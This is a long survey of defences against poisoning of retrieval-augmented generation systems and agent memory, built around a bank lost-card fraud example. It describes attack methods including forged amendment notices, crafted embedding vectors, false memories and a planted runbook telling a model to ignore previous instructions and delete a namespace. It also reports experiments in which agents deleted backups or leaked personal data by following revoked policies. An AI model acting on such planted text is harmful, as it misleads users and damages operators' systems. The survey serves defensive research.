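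Both verifiers accepted a poisoned pack signed with the publisher's current key. Its passages reached the context for all 30 targeted questions and filled an average of 2.9 of the 3 slots. The model had answered all 30 correctly before the update and answered none correctly afterwards. It gave the attacker's answer in only 47% of cases, so the attack success rate (ASR) counted less than half of the answers that the update made wrong.

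A signature therefore proves who approved a text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is true. If an employee accidentally swaps two digits in the lost-card number and then signs the page, the wrong number will still have a valid signature. A thief with that employee's key can sign a wrong number on purpose.

False text can also get a trusted label without the attacker having anyone's key. Karunanidhi cites Louck's argument that an attacker can pass untrusted text through an agent's own summaries. If the bank's assistant reads the fraudster's forum post and saves a summary, the summary may look like the assistant's own work. Patil proposes giving any combined text the label of its least trusted source, so that the summary is trusted no more than the forum.

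### Text and vectors that the check does not cover

Retrieval systems also store data derived from documents, and checks on the documents may not cover that data. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports this gap in a system that answers questions about UK building rules. The system uses LightRAG, which retrieves passages and also builds a graph of the things the documents mention and the relationships between them, with a short written description of each.

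He first showed why new documents need an authenticated source. He added three fake amendment notices to the undefended system, each claiming that a 2026 amendment had changed a measurement. In all 18 answers on those points, the system gave the false value and described the old one as superseded by the amendment. It usually also gave the true value as the former rule, so the strict measure of attack success recorded no successful attacks.

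He then tested a filter that withheld passages from any document whose hash was not on an approved list. The test used a different attack, aimed at the graph, on 72 questions asked three times each. ASR fell from 15.7% to 2.3%, the share of correct answers rose from 42% to 86%, and the system refused no questions. Accuracy on questions that the attacker had not targeted did not fall. These are good results for a filter that doesn't evaluate content. But every planted document was missing from the list by design, so the experiment doesn't measure how hard it is to keep the list accurate.

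None of the answers that made up the remaining 2.3% cited a planted passage. In a later run, He captured the full prompt for two such questions, and the false claim appeared in the graph's descriptions every time. LightRAG had written those descriptions during indexing, before the filter acted, and they don't record which document they came from.

A genuine amendment got around the filter in the same way. On 20 questions written to depend on the amendment, the system answered 3 correctly without it, 16 with it on the approved list, and 17 with it indexed but left off the list. The filter didn't lower the score only because the amendment's wording still reached the model through the graph. A filter that kept the amendment out would presumably have left the score near 3. The operator therefore has to check documents before indexing them and register genuine updates quickly, because a strict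 list excludes updates that aren't registered.

Vectors have a similar gap. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied document packs that come with precomputed vectors, so a small device doesn't have to compute them. A signature over the pack covers the vectors, but it doesn't show that each vector represents the text beside it. A dishonest publisher can ship harmless text with vectors chosen to make the wrong passage rank first.

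The device can recompute each vector and accept the shipped one if the two are close. It needs some tolerance because different hardware gives slightly different results, and an attacker can use that tolerance. Suppose the right passage is 40 degrees from the question and the runner-up is 43 degrees away. If the check allows a vector to move by 4 degrees, the attacker can turn the runner-up's vector to 39 degrees and put it first. In general:

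share of questions exposed = share with a gap smaller than the allowed angle

The gaps were small, and a tolerance set from ordinary differences between two number formats left exposed 98% to 100% of the questions for which the right passage would otherwise rank first. On a Raspberry Pi 5, an attack within that tolerance cut correct answers from 75% to 39%. An operator with an ordinary server can avoid the problem by discarding shipped vectors and computing new ones from the text it has admitted. This is harder on a Raspberry Pi, where embedding 950 passages took about 29 minutes.

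### Treating documents like a software supply chain

Software companies sign the components of their programs so customers can verify where each one came from. Patil's RAGShield applies this idea to government knowledge bases. Each document carries a record with a hash of its cleaned text, its source, a trust tier for that source, the signing key's fingerprint, the time and a signature. In Patil's formula, the signature covers the hash, source and time but not the trust tier. Anyone who can edit the record could therefore raise a document's tier, so the system should look up the tier from the source instead.

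RAGShield rejects unsigned and forged documents on arrival. To guard against insiders, it compares each new document with those already stored. It flags a document that resembles an authoritative one without matching it, has too few similar documents to support it, or differs greatly from the usual content on its topic. Later layers weight sources at retrieval, show the model each passage's origin and keep an audit trail.

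Patil tested the system on 500 Natural Questions passages, with 63 attack documents and 200 questions, and then ran a separate test in which an insider edited 20 existing passages. The ASRs were:

| Attacker | No defence | Signature and cleaning layer only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with unsigned documents | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with forged signatures | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider hiding text in files | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
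| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Insider editing existing passages | not reported | not reported | 17.5% |

The column for the first layer is the most convincing part of the results. It shows that signatures stopped outsiders but not insiders, as expected from their design.

The 0% results for insiders are weaker evidence. The contradiction check flags a new document when its similarity to an authoritative one falls between 0.55 and 0.92, and a genuine policy update could easily fall in that range. Patil reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but the set-up lists no genuine new documents, and the insider checks skip documents already in the knowledge base. Both the ASR and the false-positive rate stayed at 0% at every threshold Patil tried, probably because the test contained no borderline cases, although Patil takes this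 as a sign of robustness.

The insider checks also assume that the existing knowledge base is clean. ASR stayed at 0% when 2% of the knowledge base was already poisoned, rose to 5.7% when 5% was, and levelled off at 12.9% once 10% or more was. Edits to existing passages went undetected because the system treats those passages as its reference. The edits changed a single number, such as 1788 to 1789, and barely changed the vectors. Patil suggests storing a hash of each document and requiring a new signature for any change. The payment-policy example relies on the same kind of check, but an insider with a valid key could sign the altered version, so the new signature should come from someone else.

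RAGShield also comes with a bound on how well signatures work against outsiders:

ASR with signatures ≤ (1 − p) × ASR without defence

Here p is the share of documents with valid signatures. Signing 90% of the documents does not guarantee a 90% reduction in risk, because an attacker needs only one open route, and a few well-written passages can rank first in a very large collection. For example, a bank that signs every help page but still admits unsigned forum posts has not hindered a fraudster at all. The guarantee holds only when p is 1 and the system admits nothing unsigned.

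Most government documents don't yet carry signatures. Patil therefore designs intermediate trust levels but does not build them. A document's trust score would be capped at 0.5 if it was fetched over an encrypted connection from a known address, at 0.6 if its hash was recorded on entry, and at 0.8 if it was checked against several official sources.

### Screens for instructions and risky memories

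Many admission screens look for text that gives the model instructions. Patel and colleagues screen runbooks this way, the written procedures that engineers follow when a service fails. Their system uses Qwen2.5-14B (September 2024) to diagnose faults in a cluster of computers running Kubernetes, software that manages applications across them. Many people can edit the system's runbooks, which may come from a wiki, a shared code repository, or a process that indexes support tickets.

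The researchers planted a runbook with a command to ignore previous instructions and delete the namespace, the section of the cluster that holds the application. The guard checks each runbook against a short list of suspicious patterns. It was on in 80 analyses and rejected the planted runbook in all of them. In another 20 analyses with the guard off, the planted runbook reached the prompt every time, but the model never recommended deleting the namespace. At the same retrieval setting, the model named the right fault in 90% of cases with the guard and 85% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

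Patel and colleagues conclude that the guard prevented nothing in this test. The model had direct evidence of the real fault and didn't adopt an instruction that contradicted it. But 20 runs is a small sample. Even if the runs were independent, a model that adopted the instruction nearly 14% of the time would show zero cases in 20 runs about one time in 20. The researchers note that quieter wording, such as a claim that engineers normally recreate the namespace, would pass the guard. They did not test whether the model would follow it.

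Karunanidhi did test inconspicuous wording, in an agent's long-term memory. Aegis, which screens each new memory in four stages, detected 83% of a set of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless sentences full of suspicious words. Karunanidhi then added 360 false memories worded as ordinary conversation. In one, the assistant told a user with 20 Spotify playlists that there were 15. Aegis accepted all 360. They made up only 1.2% of the stored memories, but they cut the agent's accuracy on 120 questions from 85% to 30%.

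The false memories contained no instructions for a screen to detect, so a screen could reject the playlist claim only if it had another source for the number of playlists. The planted text was written in a single attempt and not tuned against the screen, so a determined attacker could probably do more damage.

In Forcepoint's proposal, which ITPro covered in August 2026, Faizan suggests storing each memory with its source, its date, whether the user has confirmed it, and a risk score. A memory gains 30 points for phrases meant to steer later behaviour, such as "from now on", and 30 for a contact or web domain that is new to the organisation. It gains 40 if it contradicts an existing memory and 20 if it concerns a sensitive subject such as payment instructions or security contacts. Source reputation also counts, though Faizan gives no point value for it. The system can reject a high-scoring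 memory, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user to confirm it.

The contradiction rule is the most useful of these because it compares the new claim with something already stored. A plain statement that the lost-card line has moved to the fraudster's number would score 90, with 30 points for the unfamiliar contact, 40 for the contradiction and 20 for the subject. A genuine change of number would also score 90, so staff can use the score to decide which changes to check but not to determine which are true.

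This is a vendor's proposal with a short demonstration program, and Faizan reports no detection or false-positive rates. The program uses simpler rules than the proposal and blocks a memory at 50 points. An unconfirmed memory starts with 25 points and the word "contact" adds 25, so the program would block the harmless memory "the user prefers contact by email". An operator adopting the idea would have to set the weights using its own records.

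### Adding correct documents

Besides keeping bad documents out, an operator can add good ones. RAG Security Bench, the source of the earlier figures on expanded Natural Questions data, gives the clearest measurement of how much this helps. Zhang and colleagues chose 100 questions for which the system did not give the attacker's answer before the attack. Contriever, a standard retriever, gave GPT-4o mini the five passages closest to each question, and they averaged the results over five runs.

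They expanded four other question sets in the same way as Natural Questions. In the original Natural Questions data, retrieval found only one correct passage for most questions, even without an attack. With the expanded collections, it found more correct passages, and these were closer to the question. Under black-box PoisonedRAG, the share of correct answers rose from 0.27 on the original data to 0.65 on the medium expansion and 0.89 on the large one.

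CorruptRAG, in the variant that a language model rewrites, held up best overall:

| Question set | PoisonedRAG ASR: original, medium, large | CorruptRAG ASR: original, medium, large |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.62, 0.11, 0.03 | 0.88, 0.50, 0.20 |
| HotpotQA | 0.81, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.99, 0.47, 0.12 |
| MS MARCO | 0.81, 0.30, 0.08 | 0.96, 0.66, 0.44 |
| BoolQ | 0.65, 0.35, 0.11 | 0.91, 0.48, 0.18 |
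| SQuAD | 0.91, 0.21, 0.04 | 0.96, 0.65, 0.33 |

This CorruptRAG variant had the highest ASR of the seven targeted attacks on four of the five large expansions. On the fifth, BoolQ, the version of PoisonedRAG with access to the retriever's parameters had the highest ASR, at 0.21. The benchmark's introduction credits the other CorruptRAG variant with resilience to expansion, but that variant's ASR fell to 0.00 on the large Natural Questions expansion.

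Retrieving more passages does not replace adding correct ones to the knowledge base. On the original Natural Questions data, most attacks remained highly effective as the number of retrieved passages rose from 5 to 30, because the extra passages were mostly irrelevant. On the medium expansion, retrieving more passages made both CorruptRAG variants more effective.

These results probably overstate what an operator would gain. Zhang and colleagues knew which questions were under attack and what the right answers were, so they could add passages where they would help. The attacker also did not respond by planting more text. An operator has to guess which subjects need more coverage and keep the added documents up to date.

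Rare and private facts are harder still to cover with independent sources. Many writers have independently described the causes of the First World War, but only the bank can confirm its lost-card number. The bank could put the number on ten pages, which might push the fraudster's post out of the top k. But those pages would all copy one original, so a digit changed there would appear on all ten, and a duplicate screen might remove nine of them. Similarly, an agent's memory of how many playlists a user has may come from a single conversation. Protecting such facts depends mostly on who can change the original record and who checks the change.

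## Retiring outdated records and removing poisoned ones

A record can pass every check at entry and still become wrong later. Suppose that in June the bank approves version eight of its payment policy, which lowers the limit for a single manager's approval from £10,000 to £5,000. The bank keeps version seven because auditors may ask what the rule was in March. A clerk then asks whether a £7,000 payment needs a second approval. The retriever returns both versions, and under version seven one approval is enough.

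Version seven passes any provenance check because it came from the right department, authorised editors signed it, and nobody has altered it since. It still passes after the bank replaces it, even though it is no longer valid at retrieval time. A signature from last year can't reflect a decision made in June.

### Validity dates, status fields and a filter

The bank can store that decision in fields attached to each record: the date it takes effect, the date it lapses, its current status, and the version that replaces it. The system then applies a rule whenever it reads the knowledge base:

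admit a record only if start date ≤ today < end date, and status = in force

An empty end date means the record has no planned end. The bank uses dates for changes it knows about in advance, such as an interest rate that runs until 31 December, and the status field for sudden ones, such as closing a phone line overnight. When an auditor asks about March, the system looks up the record that was in force then, so version seven is still available.

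The rule should run before the retriever picks its top k results, because retired versions could otherwise take up most of them. Every program that reads the knowledge base also has to apply the rule, since any program that doesn't can still retrieve version seven.

Many agent-memory systems already use soft revocation. When a new fact contradicts an old one, the system marks the old one as invalid but keeps it in storage. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark makes any difference when an agent later reads the store.

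### A revoked policy in five memory systems

The researchers tested Graphiti and Zep, which share an engine, along with mem0, langmem and cognee. They gave each store a revoked policy that allowed a harmful action and a current policy that forbade it. They then asked an ordinary question on the subject, passed the returned records to an agent, and noted whether it chose the safe or unsafe action. The agent saw only the text of the records, without their dates or status, which the paper describes as standard practice in applications. They ran ten trials for each pairing of nine scenarios with nine models, for a total of 810 trials per set-up.

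In the main test, the researchers wrote the revocation mark into the store themselves wherever the system allowed it. Two set-ups then returned the revoked policy with its status visible to the application: Graphiti as shipped, and mem0 after the researchers had switched off its filter for expired records. Both ranked the revoked policy first in every scenario. Across these two set-ups, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials:

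| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Prompt to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Output filter that blocks actions against current policy | 18.1% |
| Store-level filter that returns only records not marked revoked | 0% |

The prompt did little because nothing in the context showed which of the two policy statements was current, so the model had to guess which one to disregard. Shen and colleagues did not try the prompt with each record's date and status included, which would have been a fairer test of prompting. They gave the output filter the text of the revoked policy, an advantage no real system would have, and agents still took the unsafe action about two-fifths as often as they did with no defence.

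The clearest evidence about the cause comes from mem0. With its expiry filter on, as shipped, agents took no unsafe actions in 810 trials. With the filter off and the same data stored, they took 341. mem0 therefore enforced revocation by default when the mark was there, which qualifies the claim in the paper's abstract that no system does.

All nine models were susceptible, though to very different degrees:

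| Model | No defence | Prompt | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60.0% | 46.1% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.9% | 50.6% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.6% | 43.9% | 23.9% |
| Grok-4 | 52.2% | 47.8% | 33.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 41.1% | 33.9% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 38.9% | 43.3% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 26.7% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 15.0% | 9.4% | 11.7% |

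The store-level filter reduced every model's rate to zero. The verification prompt made no difference to GLM-5.2 and slightly raised the rate for Gemma. Capability doesn't explain the differences between models, since the highest and lowest rates both belong to models the researchers class as efficient rather than flagship. A stronger model has no more information than a weaker one about which policy is in force.

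Results varied even more across scenarios than across models. Without a safety rule in the system prompt, agents sent personal data to outside vendors in 94.4% of trials, rolled back a production system in 87.8%, and approved a software release with too few reviewers in 77.8%. In a fourth scenario, the stored record was an instruction to grant access rather than a policy, and agents followed it in 63.9% of trials.

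In the other five scenarios, the system prompt explicitly forbade the unsafe action, and agents took it in 12.9% of trials. Most of those cases came from one scenario, in which agents deleted backups in 46.1% of trials. The two groups of scenarios also differ in other ways, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the rule. Models may refuse to waive a login check or delete audit logs whatever the prompt says.

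The 43.1% is therefore an average over situations the researchers chose, and a different mix would give a different figure. They also wrote both policies in each pair. The revoked policies tended to use more absolute wording, which the researchers think helped those policies rank first. The filter's result of zero doesn't depend on the mix of scenarios, but it does depend on the store having a correct mark in every trial.

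### Systems that fail to record the change

In ordinary use, a person or a program has to set that mark. Shen and colleagues also ran a version in which they gave each system plain text describing the change and left the system to detect that the old policy no longer applied. Graphiti recorded the revocation in four of the nine scenarios and Zep in six. Cognee, langmem and mem0 recorded it in none, although they stored both policies. Zep leaves the mark out of everything it returns, so an application using Zep cannot filter on it.

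Unsafe actions were rarer in this version on some systems. With no defence, agents took them in 10% of trials on Graphiti and 5% on cognee, compared with 45% on Zep. One likely reason is that some of the stored text still included the fact that a new rule had replaced the old one, information the model lacked in the main test.

An operator can avoid relying on automatic detection by making it part of the approval process to mark old records as outdated. When staff publish version eight of a record, the publishing software should mark version seven as outdated in the same step, and it should block publication if it can't find the version being replaced.

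Version-aware retrieval builds this kind of record-keeping into the retriever. Shen and colleagues describe three designs. VersionRAG keeps every update in a graph that records the order of versions and what changed between them, so the system can answer from a particular version. MemStrata applies a fixed rule that marks a fact's older value invalid when there is a newer one, and excludes the older value from retrieval. ConflictRAG uses a trained classifier to find contradictions among the retrieved passages and sorts them into factual disagreements, changes over time and differences of opinion. It then ranks the sources by signs of authority and recency in their text.

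Ordinary retrieval handles versions badly. On a benchmark of documents with several versions, it answered 58% of questions correctly, and a graph-based variant answered 64%. However, a rule that prefers the newest statement can help an attacker who can write one. In a CorruptRAG passage, the attacker claims that the true answer is out of date, and such a rule acts on claims like that. ConflictRAG seems the most exposed of the three because it takes its evidence of recency from the passage itself. The bank should let a new record retire an old one only if the new record's author has authority over the old one, so that a forum post can never retire a help page.

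### A guard for stores without usable marks

For applications that can't rely on marks, Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the agent and the store. It withholds any record that the store reports as revoked, then compares the remaining records in pairs. To count as a conflict, two records must be about the same subject, which the guard judges from their words:

overlap = content words in both records ÷ content words in the shorter record

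The overlap must be at least 0.45, and the records must appear to disagree. Signs of disagreement are words with opposite meanings, amounts with no value in common, or different numbers of negations. "Payments above £10,000 need further approval" and "Payments above £5,000 need further approval" share nearly all their words but not their amounts, so the guard withholds the older record. If it has no dates to compare, it keeps both records and reports the conflict.

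When dates were missing, an early version of the guard used the order of the search results to decide which record to keep, but that order reflects relevance, not age. On a store that supplied no dates or status, the guard withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%.

The final version of the guard matched the store-level filter wherever a correct mark existed, as expected, because both read the same field. The plain-text version of the experiment was a more informative test. On the two mem0 set-ups, the store-level filter left 5 and 24 unsafe actions in 810 trials, and the guard left none. On Zep, the guard lowered the count only from 364 to 315. It caught just 4 of the 14 revoked records there, because Zep splits a policy into several pieces and marks only some of them. On cognee and Graphiti, agents took slightly more unsafe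 actions with the guard than without it.

The guard also wrongly withheld 22 of the 132 current records, or one in six, that the stores returned across the six set-ups in the plain-text test. It withheld none in the main test. An operator might accept the plain-text rate for a while if the guard sends each conflict to staff, but repairing the marks is the better remedy.

### Copies that the filter doesn't catch

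Even a perfect filter fails once an agent has acted on an old rule and saved its decision. In a follow-up on Graphiti, Shen and colleagues took the runs in which an agent had chosen the unsafe action and stored that choice as a new record. The filter let the new record through because it was current, and later agents took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs. When the decision went through Graphiti's normal intake instead, Graphiti kept few of these records, and that rate was 8% to 13%.

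Adding a reviewer that reads from the same store doesn't help much either. The researchers had a second agent review the subject using its own, differently worded question. When the first agent had made the unsafe choice, the reviewer made it too in 341 of 354 runs. With the filter on every agent's reads, neither agent made it in any run. If an application filters only the first agent's reads, the reviewer would still work from the revoked policy.

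### Ordinary decay

Many wrong records have no newer version to contradict them. Someone mistypes a figure, or a page gathers notes that don't belong there. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, measured how much different kinds of damage matter. They began with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and turned each of 14,042 questions into a short reference article that names the correct option. A language model then wrote 12 damaged versions of each article, covering four kinds of damage at three levels of severity:

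- Factual corruption replaces the correct option with a plausible wrong one.
- Contradiction keeps the correct option but adds a statement that another one is right.
- A numeric typo drops, adds or swaps a digit but leaves the letter of the correct option alone.
- Relevance poisoning adds a few sentences on something else.

All 182,546 articles went into one index, and a filter controlled which kind the retriever could return. Five models answered 700 questions under 15 conditions, using a neutral prompt that did not tell them to distrust the documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three levels of severity:

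| Documents | Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Numeric typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
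| Everything mixed | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

Every model did worse with factually corrupted documents than with no documents at all. Qwen3-32B was the most striking case, correctly answering 83.1% of the questions from memory but only 29.9% after reading a false article. It therefore failed to reject many articles that it had the knowledge to reject. Opus 4.6 scored lower from memory but lost far less accuracy. A verification prompt might have recovered some of these answers, but the study did not include one.

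The small loss from numeric typos is misleading for a case like the bank's. The models had to answer with a letter, and the damaged article still gave the right letter. On the help page, the phone number is the answer, so swapping two of its digits is factual corruption.

Accuracy in the mixed condition also overstates how well the models cope with damaged articles. It stayed between 75% and 95% even though about 79% of the articles that the models read were damaged. However, half of the damaged versions in the index leave the correct option untouched, and another quarter state it beside a false one.

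Contradictions did the most harm at the middle level of severity for four of the five models. Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% there and about 56% at the other two levels. Yang and colleagues caution that a language model assigned the levels without a human check, so the pattern may come from how that model wrote the statements. The articles are also artificial, and the exam questions were probably in the models' training data, so the study is more useful for ranking kinds of damage than for predicting how often a real system will fail. For maintenance, the results suggest that staff should prioritize records that state a wrong answer or contradict themselves over clutter.

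### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Once a wrong answer has reached a customer, staff have to find the passage that caused it. Both tracing systems in the survey by Xu and colleagues come from the group that built the poisoning benchmark.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user reported. It retrieves the top k passages for the question and asks a language model whether each one is meant to induce that answer, whether or not the answer is true. It removes the passages the model flags and retrieves again until the model has cleared k passages.

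In tests with three attacks on three question sets, RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. The researchers also simulated attackers who knew about RAGForensics and, for example, put the correct answer inside the poisoned passage. In those tests, it missed at most 4.7% of the poisoned passages.

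RAGForensics did much worse against passages that make a system refuse to answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, found that it missed 54% to 87% of these passages on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, because they contain instructions that misled the model judging them. Across five question sets, 55% to 97% of these attacks still worked after RAGForensics had removed the passages it found.

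Their own system, RAGOrigin, doesn't ask a model for a verdict. It ranks all stored passages by similarity to the question and feeds them to the model in batches of k, checking whether each batch reproduces the wrong answer. It stops when half of the batches have failed to do so. If five planted passages fill the first batch of five, the second batch will normally fail, which leaves ten candidates. RAGOrigin then scores each candidate:

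responsibility = (similarity to question + fit with question + support for wrong answer) ÷ 3

The similarity comes from the retriever. For the other two parts, RAGOrigin gives the passage to a small language model and measures how strongly the model predicts the words of the question and the words of the wrong answer. It puts all three parts on a common scale and averages them. It then clusters the candidates into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, and treats the high-scoring group as poisoned.

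Against nine attacks on five question sets, RAGOrigin missed at most 1% of poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean candidates. After removal, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent in model fees.

However, the clustering step always produces a high-scoring group, so it will flag some passages as poisoned even when the model's own memory caused the error. Zhang and colleagues limited these tests to errors caused by poisoning and treated distinguishing the two causes as a separate problem.

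Both tracers also assume that users report wrong answers honestly. If the fraudster reports the bank's real lost-card number as a wrong answer, RAGForensics will look for passages that support that number and find the help page. It prompts its model to ignore whether the answer is true, so the procedure does not protect the page. Staff should therefore check a reported answer against a source outside the knowledge base before they delete anything.

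### Finding the sentence inside the passage

A poisoned sentence may sit in a long page that is otherwise correct, and deleting the whole page would remove good information too. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traces errors to the exact characters responsible. The method needs a log of each answer, including the retrieved passages and the full prompt. When someone reports a wrong answer, it hides one passage at a time, runs the model again and checks whether the wrong answer goes away. It repeats this with the sentences and then the phrases in the passage that most affects the answer. It then repeatedly halves the most influential phrase to find the shortest piece that still has an effect.

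Cui and Liu measured how closely the marked characters matched the planted ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over six models, the method scored 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions, depending on the attack. On MS MARCO, whose passages come from web searches, it scored 0.69 to 0.96, lowest against GASLITE. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, which Cui and Liu adapted to mark text within passages, scored between 0.28 and 0.82 on the four models in that comparison.

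The method relies partly on finding the wrong answer's wording in a retrieved passage, which makes it better suited to attacks that state the answer outright. On MS MARCO, 25% to 48% of responses from each of five of the six models matched no planted answer, so the accuracy scores provide little information about errors of that kind. The method also looks for one or a few continuous pieces of text and could miss a false claim built up across several passages. Cui and Liu replayed the original prompts and did not test what happens when the system retrieves again from an edited knowledge base.

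### Removal, rebuilding and re-testing

When staff at the bank confirm that the assistant gave out a fraudulent number, they should block the suspect passages at once and keep copies for the investigation. They can then trace the answer to its sources, and should also check passages ranked below the top k. If the fraudster planted eight posts and the retriever returns five passages, deleting the top five moves the other three up. Staff can use the provenance records to find what else the same account has written.

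Staff also have to delete anything derived from a removed record, including summaries, saved agent decisions, cached answers, vectors, and graph descriptions, which preserved a false claim in He's LightRAG experiment. If the system stores source identifiers with every derived text, staff can delete only the affected data. Otherwise, the safest course is to discard all the derived data and rebuild it, along with the index, from the cleaned documents.

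Restoring a backup is quicker but can undo good changes. Suppose the fraudster's first post arrived on 3 March and staff discovered it on 20 March. A backup from 2 March contains no poison, but it lacks every genuine correction made since then and still lists policies retired in those weeks as in force. Staff can avoid this by restoring only the affected documents from the version log. If they have to restore everything, they should reapply the genuine changes and validity marks before putting the system back into service.

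The last step is to ask the affected questions again, in several wordings, and compare the replies with the correct answers, because the system may still answer wrongly after the attacker's answer has gone. When Zhang and colleagues removed the passages that RAGForensics had traced, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 12%, but the system answered only 40% to 84% of the questions correctly. With the fraudster's posts gone, the bank's assistant might give no number, or it might give the one that the bank retired last spring.

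Adding a correct passage for each question raised accuracy to 96–100%. But the researchers supplied the right answers and told the model to trust any passage inside a special marker. An attacker who learned the marker could put it around a false passage, so the bank would do better to restore the help page and check its status field.

If the same wrong answer comes back after removal, Zhang and colleagues conclude that poisoning did not cause it. That is reasonable if the tracer found every poisoned text, but a missed copy would produce the same result. Staff can check for a missed copy by asking the question with retrieval switched off. If the model still gives the fraudster's number, the number is stored in the model's parameters. If the number no longer appears, it is probably still coming from a text in the knowledge base.

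Staff should run these questions again after the next scheduled import. If the fraudster's post is still on the public forum, the import will put it back in the knowledge base unless the bank blocks it at entry.

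## Restricting and ranking sources at retrieval

Blocking the fraudster's account at entry keeps out his next post, but the bank may still want the rest of the forum. Its members explain things the help pages skip, such as how to get the app working on an old phone. The forum is a reasonable source for that question but a bad one for the phone number to report a lost card. Admission rules can't make this distinction because they accept or reject a document once, for every question. Retrieval controls can decide for each question which sources are eligible and how high each may rank. The controls described here leave judging a document's content to later filters.

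### Permission to read and permission to answer

A permission-aware retriever searches only the documents that the user is allowed to read. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in a security non-profit's guide to language-model risks, recommends fine-grained access controls and strict partitions between groups of users. SC Media describes an apparently hypothetical case in which a database shared by two companies returns one company's private information to the other. The same lack of separation would let one company's false documents change the other's answers.

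The search has to run with the user's access rights. If it runs under an assistant account that can open every file, a trainee's question can return the board's papers.

Permissions also limit how far a false document spreads, since a poisoned note in one clerk's private folder can mislead only that clerk. They do much less about a document that many people may read. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) considers this case with Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that answers from a company's internal documents. The attacker is an untrusted employee who tries to corrupt the answers that Copilot gives to colleagues. If a colleague has permission to read the attacker's document, a permission filter lets it through. The paper's name comes from the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority tricks a more trusted program into misusing its authority.

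The bank therefore needs a separate rule about which sources the system may use for each subject. For card security, it might accept only pages owned by the card team, even though staff can open many other documents on the subject. Systems that follow links through a graph need to repeat the permission check as they go, because a permitted passage can lead to a forbidden one. Xu and colleagues list one design, Retrieval Pivot, that checks authorisation at every step.

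### Filtering before the search

Suppose the bank bars forum posts from answers about card security, and the retriever returns five passages. The fraudster has planted four posts that repeat the customer's question, so the passages rank like this:

| Rank by similarity | Passage | Eligible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Fraudster's forum posts | No |
| 5 | Honest forum thread | No |
| 6 | Help page on lost cards | Yes |
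| 7 | Help page on stolen cards | Yes |
| 8 | Help page on replacement cards | Yes |

If the system picks the top five and then applies the rule, it removes all five and the model gets no evidence. The customer then gets neither the fraudster's number nor the bank's. If the system applies the rule before the search, the three help pages take the top places.

This can happen without an attacker. If each high-ranking passage has an independent chance e of being eligible, then:

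P(no eligible passage in the top k) = (1 − e)^k

If each retrieved passage has a 20% chance of being eligible and the system retrieves five, filtering after retrieval leaves nothing for about 33% of questions. Retrieving 50 passages before filtering almost eliminates that risk when nobody has tampered with the data, but an attacker can plant 50 posts to fill all the places. Vector databases differ in when they apply filters, so an operator should test theirs by adding ineligible documents that copy a question's wording and checking whether eligible passages still come back.

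### Separate indexes and caps

An operator can also keep trusted and open sources in separate indexes. The system searches the trusted index first, and the open one only if no trusted passage is similar enough to the question. The open index therefore has the most influence where the trusted one has gaps, and in the tests propaganda also did best on thinly covered subjects. For questions about payments or card security, the system should decline to answer when the trusted index has nothing relevant.

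Metadata filters can impose similar limits within one index, using labels such as document type, department, region or revoked status. The labels have to come from the provenance record, because a fraudster who can label his own posts will mark them as official.

A cap limits how many passages any one source can contribute. With a cap of one passage per account, only one of the fraudster's four posts could enter the context, but he could get around this by opening three more accounts. A cap on the whole forum would still limit him. A cap per website would have done little against the operation in the Demos study, which used many sites. Caps can also exclude good passages, because the three best may all be help pages, but the bank could exempt those pages.

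### Weighting relevance by reliability

Excluding a source altogether is sometimes too strict. A ranking formula can reduce its influence instead:

score = relevance × reliability

Relevance is the similarity score, and reliability is an estimate between 0 and 1 of how often the source is right. One way to estimate it is for staff to check a sample of each source's statements:

reliability = (correct statements + 1) ÷ (checked statements + 2)

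The added 1 and 2 start an unknown source at 0.5 and stop one lucky check from raising it to 1. If staff find that 17 of 60 forum statements about cards are correct, the forum gets 18 ÷ 62, or 0.29. Help pages with 95 correct out of 100 get 0.94, and branch leaflets with 15 out of 18 get 0.80. For the lost-card question, with room for three passages:

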